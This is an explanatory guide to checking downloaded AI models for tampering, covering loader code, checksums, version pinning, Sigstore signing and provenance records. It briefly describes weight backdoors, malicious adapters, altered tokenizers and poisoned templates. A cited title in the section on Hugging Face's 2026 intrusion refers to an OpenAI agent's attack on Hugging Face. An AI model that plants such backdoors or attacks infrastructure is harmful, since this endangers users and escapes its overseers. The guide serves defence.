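# Checking Downloaded AI Models for Tampering, Malicious Loader Code and Backdoors

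## What a model download contains and where it can be altered

A trained AI model is distributed as a set of files. Companies and research groups upload these files to a hub, a public site that hosts models, and others download them to run on their own machines. Hugging Face, the largest hub, hosted around 2.1 million models in January 2026 (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, 2026). The machine that loads a model often holds passwords, access tokens and private data, so anyone deciding whether to load a download needs to know which of its files can affect the machine and who could have changed them before they arrived.

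Kimi K2.7 Code, a coding model from Moonshot AI, is a typical large release. A third-party copy on Hugging Face (*Kimi K2.7 Code*) has 87 files and takes up 595 GB.

| Part | Files in this download | Size | Data or code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 64 files in the safetensors format, plus an index | 595 GB | Data |
| Configuration | config.json and two smaller JSON files | 6 kB | Data, but it can point to code |
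| Tokenizer | tiktoken.model and a settings file | 2.8 MB | Data |
| Chat template | chat_template.jinja | 2.4 kB | A small program that a template engine runs |
| Python files | Nine files | 208 kB | Code |
| Documents | README, licence, notices, two folders | 18 kB without the folders | Text for people, sometimes with commands to run |

The weights are the numbers the model learned in training. They make up the checkpoint, the model's saved state. The configuration records the architecture, such as the number of layers. The tokenizer splits text into the units the model handles. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes the chat template as a Jinja template that converts a list of messages into a string ready for the tokenizer. Jinja is a small language for filling in text.

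The repository includes Python files because a configuration file can no longer describe every model. Early neural networks consisted of standard layers, Siddiq and colleagues explain, but a developer who invents a new way of encoding word positions has to ship the program that does it. These files are called loader code because they run to load or start the model. The loader, the library function that reads the checkpoint and rebuilds the model in memory, finds them through the configuration. In the example in *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026), the auto_map field in config.json links each step of loading to a class in one of the repository's Python files. If the user has enabled the trust_remote_code option, the library downloads those files and runs them. Changing a line in config.json can therefore change which code runs, even though it is a data file.

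Switching the option on is common and does not suggest bad intent. The usage example on Moonshot AI's own page and NVIDIA's example for its Nemotron 3 Nano model both do so. Users can sometimes load a model without it. Hugging Face's Transformers library now has its own classes for Kimi K2.5, whose architecture K2.7 Code shares, so a recent version may be able to load K2.7 Code without the repository's Python. The amount of code does not shrink with the model. For example, yujiepan's miniature test repository, *deepseek-v3.1*, has less than 10 MB of weights but still contains 86 kB of Python.

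Publishers differ in what they supply as data and what they supply as code. DeepSeek released V4 Pro with a folder of Python scripts in place of a chat template. vLLM, a program for serving language models, has a built-in equivalent, so its users do not need the scripts, according to its *DeepSeek V4 Pro* guide. Users of Moonshot's Kimi K3 have less choice. Its prompt format is in a Python file that they can reach only with trust_remote_code on, as a contributor points out in *Add chat_template.jinja, byte-exact with apply_chat_template (transformers + llama.cpp)*.

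Some repositories also contain setup scripts that users run by hand. The README for DeepSeek's V3, in a copy on the platform GitCode, includes a command that users can run to convert the weights to a different number format with a script from the repository. The trust_remote_code option does not affect scripts that users start directly.

Depending on the file format, even the weights can contain code. Serialization turns an object in memory into bytes that can be stored or sent, then turned back into the object. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) divide serialization formats into two groups. Data-based formats such as safetensors can hold only values in a fixed layout, while code-based formats hold instructions for rebuilding the object. Python's own format, pickle, is code-based, and a pickle file can call functions while it is being loaded. Qin and colleagues found pickle checkpoints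 in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 Hugging Face repositories from the year to June 2026, all with more than 1,000 downloads a month.

### Three harms

The most immediate danger is malicious loader code, which runs with the same permissions as any other Python program the user starts and can read whatever the user can read. To send data out, it would normally open a socket, a connection point for communicating with another computer. It might also start a subprocess, a second program such as a command shell. Plenty of legitimate software does both, but a file that only defines the layers of a neural network rarely needs to do either. The damage can be complete before the model generates any output. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites a count of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024 and reports that new finds continued into 2025.

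An attacker can also change a model's behaviour without adding any code. They can edit the weights, or train in a weight backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen input is present. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes two attacks that leave the original weights unchanged. A malicious adapter, a small add-on file of extra weights, can change what the model does, and an altered tokenizer can change how dangerous strings are split up. Safe file formats and scanners, the tools that inspect model files for malicious content, offer little help here because, as *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) observes, they deal with code that runs at load time and don't examine the behaviour of the running model.

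The remaining harm is that the file is not the one its publisher released. The basic tool for detecting this is a hash function, which reduces a file of any size to a short value called a checksum. Any change to the file changes the checksum, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. SHA-256, the function Hugging Face displays for large files, gives a checksum of 64 characters. File names and sizes are no substitute, because different files can share both. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V3 / model-00001-of-000163.safetensors* and Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-R1 / model-00001-of-000163.safetensors* show weight files from two different models with the same name and the same displayed size, 5.23 GB, but different SHA-256 values.

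Some publishers supply a manifest, which lists the files in a release with the checksum of each. The file list of NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* includes one made with the BLAKE3 hash function. A checksum identifies a file's contents but not their source, which a digital signature can verify. The publisher computes the signature from the file (in practice, from its checksum) with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The check fails if the file has changed or if the signer used a different key.

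These harms can occur separately, so a check that rules out one may not rule out another. A publisher's genuine, unaltered release can contain dangerous loader code, through malice or carelessness, and its checksum will still match. A wrong checksum may only mean that the download was interrupted. The 2025 survey therefore recommends checksums or signatures to verify authenticity and, separately, analysis of the model for backdoors and malicious code.

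### From the publisher to the loader

The route begins with the publisher's account on the hub, and whoever controls that account can replace files. Repositories also change after release. A commit list at Palo Alto Networks shows that the maintainers of one official repository repeatedly revised its chat template and, in July 2026, added to its tokenizer settings. These are ordinary repairs, but they mean that "the publisher's version" can change unless the user names a particular revision. Outsiders can propose changes too. In *chore*, the user eltociear proposed a one-line edit to a Python configuration file in DeepSeek's R1 repository, described as a "minor fix". Nothing suggests that the edit was harmful, but a maintainer who accepts such a proposal without reading it puts a stranger's code under the publisher's name.

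In one of the three threat scenarios that Siddiq and colleagues describe, an attacker takes over a trusted maintainer's credentials and uploads a modified model to the legitimate repository. The account name is correct, the download count is high, and the checksums will match if the hub computes them from the uploaded files. Users are also more willing to enable trust_remote_code for a source they know. To notice the change, a user needs something that the attacker could not alter along with the files, such as a checksum recorded before the takeover or a signature from a key that the publisher keeps elsewhere.

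The files often pass from the hub to a mirror, which copies them, or to a converter, who rewrites them in another format. Unsloth's *Kimi K2.7 Code GGUF* is a conversion of Moonshot's model under a different account. Every converted weight file has new bytes, so Moonshot's checksums no longer apply to it and the user has to trust the converter as well as the publisher. A model card on FriendliAI's site describes a conversion of the same model that takes up about 2.05 TB. The card's author expects the original test results to carry over but has not measured whether they do. The author also advises users to compare the number of files and total bytes with the index before blaming the weights for a failed load. This check will catch an incomplete download but not a replacement of the same size.

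Attackers can exploit this habit of copying by making a malicious fork. They take a harmless model, change its loader code, and upload the result to their own repository as an improved or compatible version. The victim still has to turn on trust_remote_code, but the genuine model may require that too. The account name may be the main clue that a repository is a fork. For example, the account kepom hosts a repository tagged "uncensored" that has exactly the same name as Moonshot's, Kimi-K2.7-Code, though it shows no sign of malice. Names in the commit history are weak evidence of who made a repository, because a copy can credit people from the original project. In Hugging Face's *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2.6*, the commit that created the copy lists one of them as a co-author. An impostor can also use a famous name without forking a model, as happened with a fake OpenAI repository in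 May 2026.

The last scenario Siddiq and colleagues describe is alteration in transit to the user's machine or in the local cache, the folder where the library keeps downloaded files for reuse. An attacker who controls a mirror, registry or proxy server can change files as they pass through, and one who can write to the cache can replace a file there while the original on the hub is unchanged. The replacement persists because later loads may not need a network connection. For example, the code in vLLM's *repo utils* that reads a repository file looks for a local copy first and contacts the hub only if there is none. Unless the caller specifies a revision, it also requests "main", the branch that changes with every update.

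Users sometimes give harmful code more access themselves. On DeepSeek's page for V4 Pro, one suggested command starts the model in a Docker container, a partly isolated environment, but shares the user's Hugging Face cache with the container and passes in the access token. Harmful code in that container could alter cached files that other programs load later. If the token allowed uploads, the code could also use the account to tamper with the user's own repositories.

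All three of Siddiq and colleagues' scenarios centre on loader code. An attacker in the same positions could also change the weights, tokenizer or chat template, and the victim would not have to switch anything on. Siddiq and colleagues also consider publishers who mean no harm but leave unsafe code or credentials in their files, which others can exploit.

### The order of checks

A careful user does the checks that don't run any downloaded code first. Another reason to check the model's identity early is that reading one version's code proves little if the loader then fetches a different version.

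| Check | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Identify the account and fix an exact version | Is this the publisher's own repository, and which state of it? |
| Compare checksums | Are the bytes on this machine the ones that belong to that version? |
| Verify the signature and the provenance, a record of who made the model, from what and by which steps | Who vouches for these bytes, and where did the model come from? |
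| Look at the file formats | Can merely reading the weights run code? |
| Read the configuration, loader code and scripts | What will run, and does any of it open a socket or start a subprocess? |
| Run a scanner | Does the download show recognisable signs of malicious content? |
| Load the model in isolation | What does it do when it runs, and what can it reach if the earlier checks missed something? |
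| Test its behaviour | Does the model act as its publisher describes, including on inputs that might be triggers? |

For Kimi K2.7 Code, a reviewer can do much of this before the 595 GB download. The hub shows the account, revision and file formats, and the Python files, settings and chat template total about 220 kB, so a reviewer can fetch and read them separately. Finding out early whose repository it is may also change what the later checks have to show. If a user learns that it is kepom's and still wants the uncensored variant, they can't use Moonshot's checksums to verify whatever kepom changed. They need a reason to trust kepom and have to rely more on isolation, behavioural tests and reading the code.

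## Pinning a version and checking its checksum

A checksum comparison helps only if the user has found the right repository and later loads the same version that they checked. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Confirm the publisher's exact account name.
2. Choose a commit, which is one saved state of the repository, and download that.
3. Obtain the expected SHA-256 value of each file, if possible from somewhere other than the download site.
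4. Compute the values for the files on disk.
5. Compare every file, however small, and look for missing or extra ones.
6. Store the result with the model.

### The account and the commit

On Hugging Face, the account name is the part of a model's address before the slash. It has to match the publisher's name exactly, because everything else on the page is easy to copy. The fake OpenAI repository of May 2026, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, copied OpenAI's model card word for word. *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter on Hugging Face* (Martinez, 2026) reports that it topped the hub's trending list within 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads, before the security company HiddenLayer exposed it. OpenAI's real account is openai. A link from the publisher's own website is a better guide to the name than search results or download counts. Hugging Face also gives some organisations a verified badge, but Siddiq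 and colleagues point out that it confirms identity and is not a security audit.

The next step is to pin the version. Hugging Face keeps model repositories in Git, a version-control system that saves each state of a folder as a commit and identifies it by a 40-character hash. By default, the hub's command-line tool, hf, downloads the latest commit on the main branch. Its --revision option accepts a commit hash, a branch or a tag, according to Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*. Of these, only the commit hash always refers to the same files. A branch moves with every update. A tag is a label, such as v1.0, that the owner attaches to a commit and can delete and recreate on a different one.

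In the documentation's example, downloading the chat model Zephyr 7B prints a folder path that ends in the commit hash. A user who wants exactly that version again can put the hash in the command:

```
hf download HuggingFaceH4/zephyr-7b-beta \
  --revision 3bac358730f8806e5c3dc7c7e19eb36e045bf720
```

Pinning doesn't work for buckets, a newer kind of storage on the hub. Hugging Face describes them as mutable storage for files that don't need version control, such as training checkpoints. Someone who downloads a model from a bucket has no commit to pin and can only compare checksums.

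Pinning is easy to leave incomplete. The hash in a download command applies only to that download, so the program that loads the model needs the same hash or, better, the path of the checked folder. Siddiq and colleagues found that developers often confuse pinning with trust_remote_code and believe that setting one takes care of the other. If the auto_map field in the configuration points to a second repository, the loader code comes from there, and Transformers uses that repository's main branch unless the user also sets code_revision.

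Pinning a repository fixes its code, but that code can download other files whose versions aren't fixed. Siddiq and colleagues ran Bandit, a program that looks for insecure patterns in Python, on the files that can run when a model loads. Its most frequent medium-severity warning on Hugging Face, with 3,803 instances, was for unsafe downloads from the hub, which Bandit defines as downloads without a fixed revision.

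### How Hugging Face identifies files

The hub uses several hashes for the same repository, and comparing the wrong pair produces a false alarm.

| Identifier | Length | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Commit hash | 40 characters | The whole repository in one state |
| Git file hash (SHA-1) | 40 characters | One file stored in Git, plus a short header |
| SHA-256 value | 64 characters | The bytes of one large file |
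| Xet hash | 64 characters | One large file, as the hub's chunk-based storage divides it |

Git stores small files such as config.json and the loader code directly, and identifies each by a hash made with SHA-1, an older function than SHA-256. Git adds a header with the file's length before hashing, so an ordinary SHA-1 tool gives a different result and the user needs Git's own command, git hash-object. Large files are kept in separate storage, and for each one Git holds only a pointer, a short text file that records the large file's SHA-256 value and its size in bytes.

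The commit hash depends on the hashes of all the files in Git, including the pointers, each of which contains the SHA-256 value of a weight file. Changing a single weight would therefore change the commit hash. This lets a user check an entire release against a previously recorded commit hash, provided that their software recomputes all these hashes. Git recomputes its own hashes when it clones a repository, and Git LFS, its extension for large files, checks the SHA-256 value of what it downloads.

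The hf tool relies more on the hub. It requests a file at a given commit. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download* defines the metadata that the tool reads for each file, which includes the commit hash that the hub reports. Pinning with hf protects the user from later updates to the repository, but the user still depends on the hub to send the right files.

SHA-1 is the weakest part of this check. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 value. A dishonest publisher could exploit this by preparing both files in advance, but nobody has shown a practical way to make a new file match the SHA-1 value of one that someone else has already published. Computing SHA-256 values for the small files as well avoids the problem.

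The newer storage system, Xet, divides large files into chunks. Hugging Face's *Understand caching* explains that each chunk is a byte range of a file and that the client downloads a chunk only once, even if several files share it. The hub displays Xet's own hash for each file near the SHA-256 value. The two look alike, but an ordinary checksum tool will reproduce only the SHA-256 value. The rest of the procedure stays the same because the client reassembles the complete file before the loader reads it.

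Downloads go by default to a cache in the user's home folder. Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* describes it as a central cache for all the libraries that depend on the hub, and Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* lists applications that also use it, such as llama.cpp, a program for running language models. The cache has a folder for each commit, names each stored file by the hash of its contents, and keeps one copy of any file that several versions share. This saves space, but tampering with one stored file can then affect several versions of a model and every program that loads them. The hash in a stored file's name is set at download and stays the same if the contents later change.

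### Computing and comparing the values

The major operating systems include a tool for SHA-256: sha256sum on Linux, shasum -a 256 on macOS and Get-FileHash in Windows PowerShell. Each reads the whole file and prints 64 characters. Changing a single byte gives an unrelated result, even when the input is only five bytes long:

| Input | SHA-256 value |
|---|---|
| hello | 2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824 |
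| Hello | 185f8db32271fe25f561a6fc938b2e264306ec304eda518007d1764826381969 |

The two values have the same character in 3 of the 64 positions, and two random values would match in about 4. Changing one byte in a 5 GB weight file has the same effect, so you can't tell how much a file changed from how much its checksum changed. A program should compare the full values, because people tend to look at only the first and last few characters, and an attacker can match a handful of chosen positions by trying many variants of a file.

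The time needed to compute a checksum depends on the size of the model. A model with 70 billion weights at 2 bytes per weight takes up 140 GB, so hashing it at 1 GB per second takes about 140 seconds. Kimi K2.7 Code, at 595 GB, would take about ten minutes. If a slow disk limits the speed to 200 MB per second, the 140 GB model takes nearly 12 minutes. Downloading that model at 1 gigabit per second would take about 19 minutes, so hashing adds a noticeable but tolerable delay.

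In an ordinary download, Hugging Face's client checks only that the file's size matches the size the hub announced. A successful download is therefore not evidence that anyone computed the SHA-256 checksum of the downloaded file.

The client can make the full comparison on command. In October 2025 a contributor, hanouticelina (2025), proposed the command that became hf cache verify. It gets the list of files in a revision from the hub and matches it against the files on disk. It then computes SHA-256 values or Git's SHA-1 hashes, depending on which the hub has for each file, so it covers the small files too. For the Zephyr download, a strict check would be:

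```
hf cache verify HuggingFaceH4/zephyr-7b-beta \
  --revision 3bac358730f8806e5c3dc7c7e19eb36e045bf720 \
  --fail-on-missing-files --fail-on-extra-files
```

The --revision option makes the command compare the files with the pinned commit instead of the current main branch. The last two options make the command fail if files are missing or extra, which otherwise produces only a warning. A file with the wrong checksum always makes the command exit with an error code, which an automated script can detect. A reviewer of the proposal argued for the lenient default because people often download only part of a repository. That makes sense for finding damaged downloads, but for security, extra files are worth checking because one could be a Python module that someone has added to the folder for the loader code to import.

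Other tools may check less. For example, hf_fetch_model, a third-party client, compares cached files with the SHA-256 values in the hub's large-file records, but files stored directly in Git have no such record. Users should find out which files a tool covers before relying on its "verified" message.

The user should store a manifest that lists the path, size and SHA-256 value of every file, along with the repository's name, the full commit hash, the date and the source of the expected values. Keeping a copy on a system that the model's machine can't write to lets the user repeat the check later without contacting the hub. Signing the manifest lets other people confirm who made it. The manifest can leave out .cache/huggingface, a subfolder that hf adds for its own metadata when the user downloads with the --local-dir option.

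### When the checksums match and the model is still unsafe

The command hf cache verify checks files against checksums from the same hub that supplied the files, so anything uploaded from a hijacked account will also pass. An attacker who controls the hub's servers could change a file and its checksum together, even for a pinned commit.

In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into part of its production infrastructure, which made an attack on the hub itself a practical concern. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (hosted applications), and said its published packages and container images were clean.

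These findings are reassuring, but they depend on what the investigators could examine. The company's later reconstruction of the intrusion, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers the roughly 17,600 attacker actions that the company could recover. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of an unauthorised package does not prove that the intruder had no write access. Users with their own checksums from before July could test their models directly. Someone who first downloaded a model in August could look for checksums on the publisher's website or ask someone with an older copy.

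Users who check files by hand most often miss the small ones. The hub displays SHA-256 values for large files, so a user who copies them from the file pages may check only those files. For Kimi K2.7 Code, this would cover nearly all of the 595 GB but none of the nine Python files, which are the part of the download most able to harm the machine.

A file can also change after the check. An early version of hanouticelina's code handled the case where someone deletes or replaces a file while the command is running. The reviewer recommended removing this, assuming that people won't modify the files while they run the command. That is reasonable for accidents, but an attacker who can write to the cache may change a file during the check or wait until it is over. It is safer to put the model in a folder that the loading program can read but not write to, compute the checksums there and load from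 that path. Setting the HF_HUB_OFFLINE variable prevents the hub client from fetching anything newer.

Transformers copies a repository's Python loader code to a separate folder and runs it from there. The `hf cache verify` command doesn't check that copy. Emptying the folder before loading makes Transformers copy the checked files again.

A file that was harmful from the start also passes a checksum check. Anyone who compared the fake privacy filter's checksums with the hub's values would have found a match. Once somebody has identified a malicious file, defenders can use its checksums to find copies on other machines and under other names.

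Copying a model to another repository leaves its bytes unchanged, so each unmodified file should still match the SHA-256 value from Moonshot's repository, even if the copy has different commits. A community conversion, such as Unsloth's GGUF version, has no original checksum to match. A user can pin its commit and record its checksums to detect later changes, but this won't verify that the files came from Moonshot's release.

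The user can establish that connection by downloading the original, verifying it and repeating the conversion with the same tool version and settings. If the tool always produces identical output, the checksums of the two conversions should match. If its output varies, the user can discard the downloaded conversion and keep their own. Either way, they have to download the full 595 GB original, which people often choose a smaller conversion to avoid.

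## Signatures and records of origin

A signature ties a release's checksums to an identity. The publisher signs the manifest, and a user who knows which key or account to expect can check the signature no matter which hub or mirror supplied the files. An attacker who hijacks the publisher's hub account still needs the signing key or login to sign new files as the publisher.

*Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) argues that signing is still necessary even though large hubs have their own security controls. Those controls don't extend beyond the hub to mirrors, corporate proxies, re-hosted copies or transfers to a network with no internet connection.

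The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that users first decide whether they trust the signer's identity, then verify the signature, and only then rely on the signed information.

### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a format from the Open Source Security Foundation for signing a whole model folder at once. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a separate signature file that covers the weights, configuration, tokenizer and everything else in the release. The model's own files stay unchanged. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains the layers of the signature file, from the inside out:

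| Layer | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes | A checksum for each file | Reveal a change to any file |
| in-toto statement | The manifest, with each file's path and checksum | Puts the list in a standard form for claims about software |
| Signed envelope (DSSE) | The statement and the signature over it | Keeps the list and its signature together |
| Sigstore bundle | The envelope, plus a public key or certificate and any log entry | Supplies what a verifier needs to check the signature |

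For Kimi K2.7 Code, the manifest would have up to 87 entries. The publisher would sign the manifest, and its checksums would extend the protection to all 595 GB. Signing each file separately would be weaker because, as Red Hat points out, users could combine validly signed files that don't belong together, such as new weights and an old tokenizer. A single signature over the manifest specifies which files belong together. Separate checksums in the manifest are still useful because a computer can calculate them in parallel.

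A signature protects only the files listed in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and wrapper code, which many publishers leave unsigned even when they sign the weights. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would stop the attack.

### Three ways to sign

The simplest way to sign a model is with a bare key, one that isn't linked to a name. Every user then has to obtain the genuine public key, and anyone who steals the private key can sign as the publisher until users learn of the theft. Publishers can reduce the risk of theft by keeping the private key in a hardware device.

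A certificate links a public key to a name. A certificate authority, which may belong to the publisher's own company, signs the certificate. Users then need only the authority's root certificate, even if the publisher later changes its signing key. A self-signed certificate is not signed by a separate authority, so users have to obtain it as carefully as a bare key.

The remaining method uses Sigstore, an open-source project that lets publishers sign with an existing login. The process, as Sigstore describes it, has five steps:

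1. The signer logs in through OpenID Connect, the protocol behind many "sign in with Google" buttons, and receives a token with their email address. An automated build system can use its own identity instead.
2. The signing program creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the identity to the public key.
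4. The program signs the manifest and discards the private key.
5. The program records the manifest's checksum, the signature and the certificate in Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones.

The certificate is valid for only 10 minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*. Users can still verify the signature years later because the log entry's timestamp shows that the signing took place before the certificate expired.

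This leaves no long-lived key to steal, but attackers can target the publisher's login instead. Anyone who takes over the email account or the login service can obtain a certificate in the publisher's name. The resulting signature appears in a public log, so the misuse can be detected if someone is watching. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue insider who tries to release a model as if the company had signed it. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the main OMS tool, advises signers to monitor the log for their own identity.

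### Checking a Granite model

IBM signs models in its Granite family with Sigstore and publishes instructions for checking them. The user downloads the repository with Git and makes sure that Git LFS has fetched the weights. Otherwise the folder contains only pointers and the check fails for a harmless reason. The user then installs the model-signing tool and runs this command in the model's folder:

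```
model_signing verify sigstore . \
  --signature model.sig \
  --identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com \
  --identity_provider "$IBM_PROVIDER" \
  --ignore-paths .git --ignore-paths .gitattributes
```

`$IBM_PROVIDER` stands for the address of IBM's login service, which IBM gives in full. The tool checks that the certificate came from Fulcio, that it names this email address and login service, and that the signature is in the log. It then hashes the files on disk and compares the hashes with the signed manifest. IBM's text spells the email address in lower case, but its command uses capitals. Copying the command's spelling is safest, since the comparison may be case-sensitive.

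The result depends on what has changed and on the options the user chose:

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Someone changes a file | Fails |
| Someone deletes a file | Fails |
| Someone adds a file | Fails, unless the user allows unsigned files |
| The change is in an ignored path | Passes |
| A different identity signed the model | Fails, if the verifier checks the identity |
| An attacker substitutes an older signed release | Passes |
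| The signature file is missing | No verification is possible |

When Red Hat tested the tool on Granite 3.2 2B by removing config.json, it reported a signature mismatch. To catch added files, NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* recommends the strict setting in production. The --ignore-unsigned-files option would let through an added Python module. Strict checking can cause false alarms, for example from hf's .cache/huggingface folder, which the user may need to exclude.

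Red Hat's demonstration also shows why the signer's identity matters. The person running it signed IBM's model with their own login, and verification succeeded because the command specified that login as the expected identity. Anyone with an accepted account can sign a modified model the same way, and a script that checks only whether the signature is mathematically valid would accept it. The official tool therefore has no default identity and requires the user to supply one.

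The signer's identity should come from somewhere an attacker on the hub couldn't edit. IBM, for example, publishes the identity for its Granite models on its own website. If a user copies the signer's name from the model card in the repository they are checking, an attacker who hijacked the account could have changed the name and signed the files to match. Certificates raise the same problem. In NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the user downloads both the models and NVIDIA's certificate from NVIDIA's NGC catalogue, so someone who controlled the catalogue could replace both. Comparing the certificate with a copy saved from an earlier download would reveal the change.

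*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) observes that Sigstore's log records the signer but not the registry that distributed the file, so the signature check does not depend on which hub hosts the model. An unmodified copy of Granite under a stranger's account would pass, which is useful for mirrors, but a malicious fork with altered loader code would fail, provided that the user still expects IBM as the signer.

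Kliukovkin (2026) explains in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that an attacker who controls the storage can substitute an older release with a known flaw, or a different model from the same signer, and still pass a signature check because the signature is genuine. He suggests checking the model's name and version as well as the signer. Users can also pin the release by its recorded checksums. He recommends that automated systems refuse to start a model if the signature is missing or the verifier crashes, because an attacker who can alter the model can just as easily delete its signature.

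CoSAI recommends verifying after the download and again just before loading, since someone could change the files in between.

### Adoption since 2023

Publishers on Hugging Face could sign individual Git commits before OMS existed, but few did. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 repositories, or 0.21%. According to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), Hugging Face marked valid signatures on its website but didn't publish its users' public keys, so downloaders mostly had to rely on Hugging Face's own verification.

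NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and says it was the first major model hub to offer signing. The catalogue displays a "Signed" badge, but users have to download the signature and certificate and run the verification themselves. NVIDIA's example of the badge shows a page for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature identifies NVIDIA as the publisher of that copy, but can't show that Meta released the same weights.

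*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the model-signing tool, released on 4 April 2025. The OMS specification followed in June. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a more automatic approach tested by Kaggle, Google's hub. The prototype signed each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, then verified the signature and displayed the result. This makes signing almost effortless for publishers, but a thief who took over a publisher's Kaggle account could presumably also get valid signatures for malicious uploads. A separate signing identity protects better against that.

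The tools are still changing. Version 1.1.1 of the signing tool, from October 2025, is labeled "Alpha", and IBM calls its own model signing experimental.

Most of the missing work is on the user's side. In July 2026 Kliukovkin wrote that enforcing signature checks when models are downloaded for serving "remains manual". Red Hat ships a component that can check signatures on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, but administrators have to choose which workloads it covers. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe, a widely used program for serving models on Kubernetes. His design was under review and not part of the released software.

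No major hub or loader appears to have made OMS verification a default since then. Users of Hugging Face, Transformers or vLLM in October 2026 should assume that nobody has checked a model's signature unless they have checked it themselves or set up a system that does. Many models will have no signature to check. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* describes signing of whole releases as rare on open hubs.

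Verifying a signed model adds little time if the software hashes the files as they download. When Kliukovkin did this with a 140 GB model, hashing added less than 0.1% to the download time, whereas reading the files again afterwards added 53%. He didn't time the signature check itself, but how long it takes doesn't depend on the size of the model.

### How the publisher made the file

A valid signature on a finished model doesn't show how the publisher made it. The training data may have contained poisoned examples, or an insider may have swapped the weights before signing. Google (2025) says signing protects users only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as soon as possible after training and again at publication, which would expose a swap between the two signings.

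A provenance attestation is a signed statement of the inputs and steps that produced a model. CoSAI distinguishes this from a claim that a model has a certain checksum. Someone who fine-tunes a model, for example, could list the original model's checksum and the training dataset as inputs, then sign the new weights. The original publisher's signature does not match the new weights, but the attestation links them to the original model. CoSAI also allows for signed claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a test.

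SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an existing framework for records of origin for ordinary software. Google (2023) proposed applying it to models in October 2023, and the model-signing project includes a separate tool that creates SLSA records for models built on GitHub Actions or Google Cloud. So far, OMS signatures mostly cover file integrity. The format has space for details from the model card, but according to the tool's documentation, filling it is still only planned.

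Many people who run models on their own computers use quantized versions, which store the weights with fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16, to fit in less memory. A signature on the full-size weights doesn't cover the quantized file. A user can repeat the conversion to check that the file came from the signed weights, but only if they know how the original conversion was done. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) investigated how often publishers provide enough information to do this.

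Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face with models in GGUF, the format that llama.cpp uses. Of these, 198 contained suitable files. By a generous count, the source weights and any calibration data were available for 148. None recorded the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and settings behind the quantization program. Only 19 model cards named the version of llama.cpp. By Liu and Tsai's standard, an outsider could verify none of the 198.

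That standard is strict, and GGUF has no field for the build environment, so the zero was partly inevitable. A user can also guess the environment and see whether the result matches. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files, one 4-bit and one 8-bit from each of four repositories by the same publisher. Using only the information on the model cards, they reproduced the weights in one of the eight files. They then added the missing number format of each block of weights and whether the compiler combined multiplication and addition into one step, which changes the rounding. With these details, they reproduced seven files on an x86 processor and five on an Arm processor.

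Turning off the combined step made the tested 4-bit and 5-bit conversions identical across two different computers, with no measurable loss of quality. Calibration data was harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recalculated one model's calibration file from the same text the publisher used, and none of its 186 entries matched exactly. Using their file instead of the publisher's changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. Publishers therefore need to supply the calibration file itself and record its checksum.

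If a user repeats a conversion and gets the same weights as the download, the converter worked faithfully from the source. A mismatch is much less informative, because the cause may be tampering or only a different compiler. A signature from the converter doesn't settle the matter, since a dishonest converter can sign a tampered file too. Liu and Tsai propose that converters sign a list of everything they used, including the source weights, settings, calibration file and build environment, so that others can repeat the conversion.

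### Proposals for a complete record

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records from the training data to the model's individual answers. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and submission doesn't make it a standard or mean the IETF endorses it. The first version dates from 31 March 2026, and Liu and Tsai cite a revision from August.

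The chain has up to five records. The first covers the training data, and the others cover the full-size weights, any quantized version, the deployment on a particular server and each output. Every record after the first contains a checksum of an earlier one, so an auditor can trace an output back to the training data.

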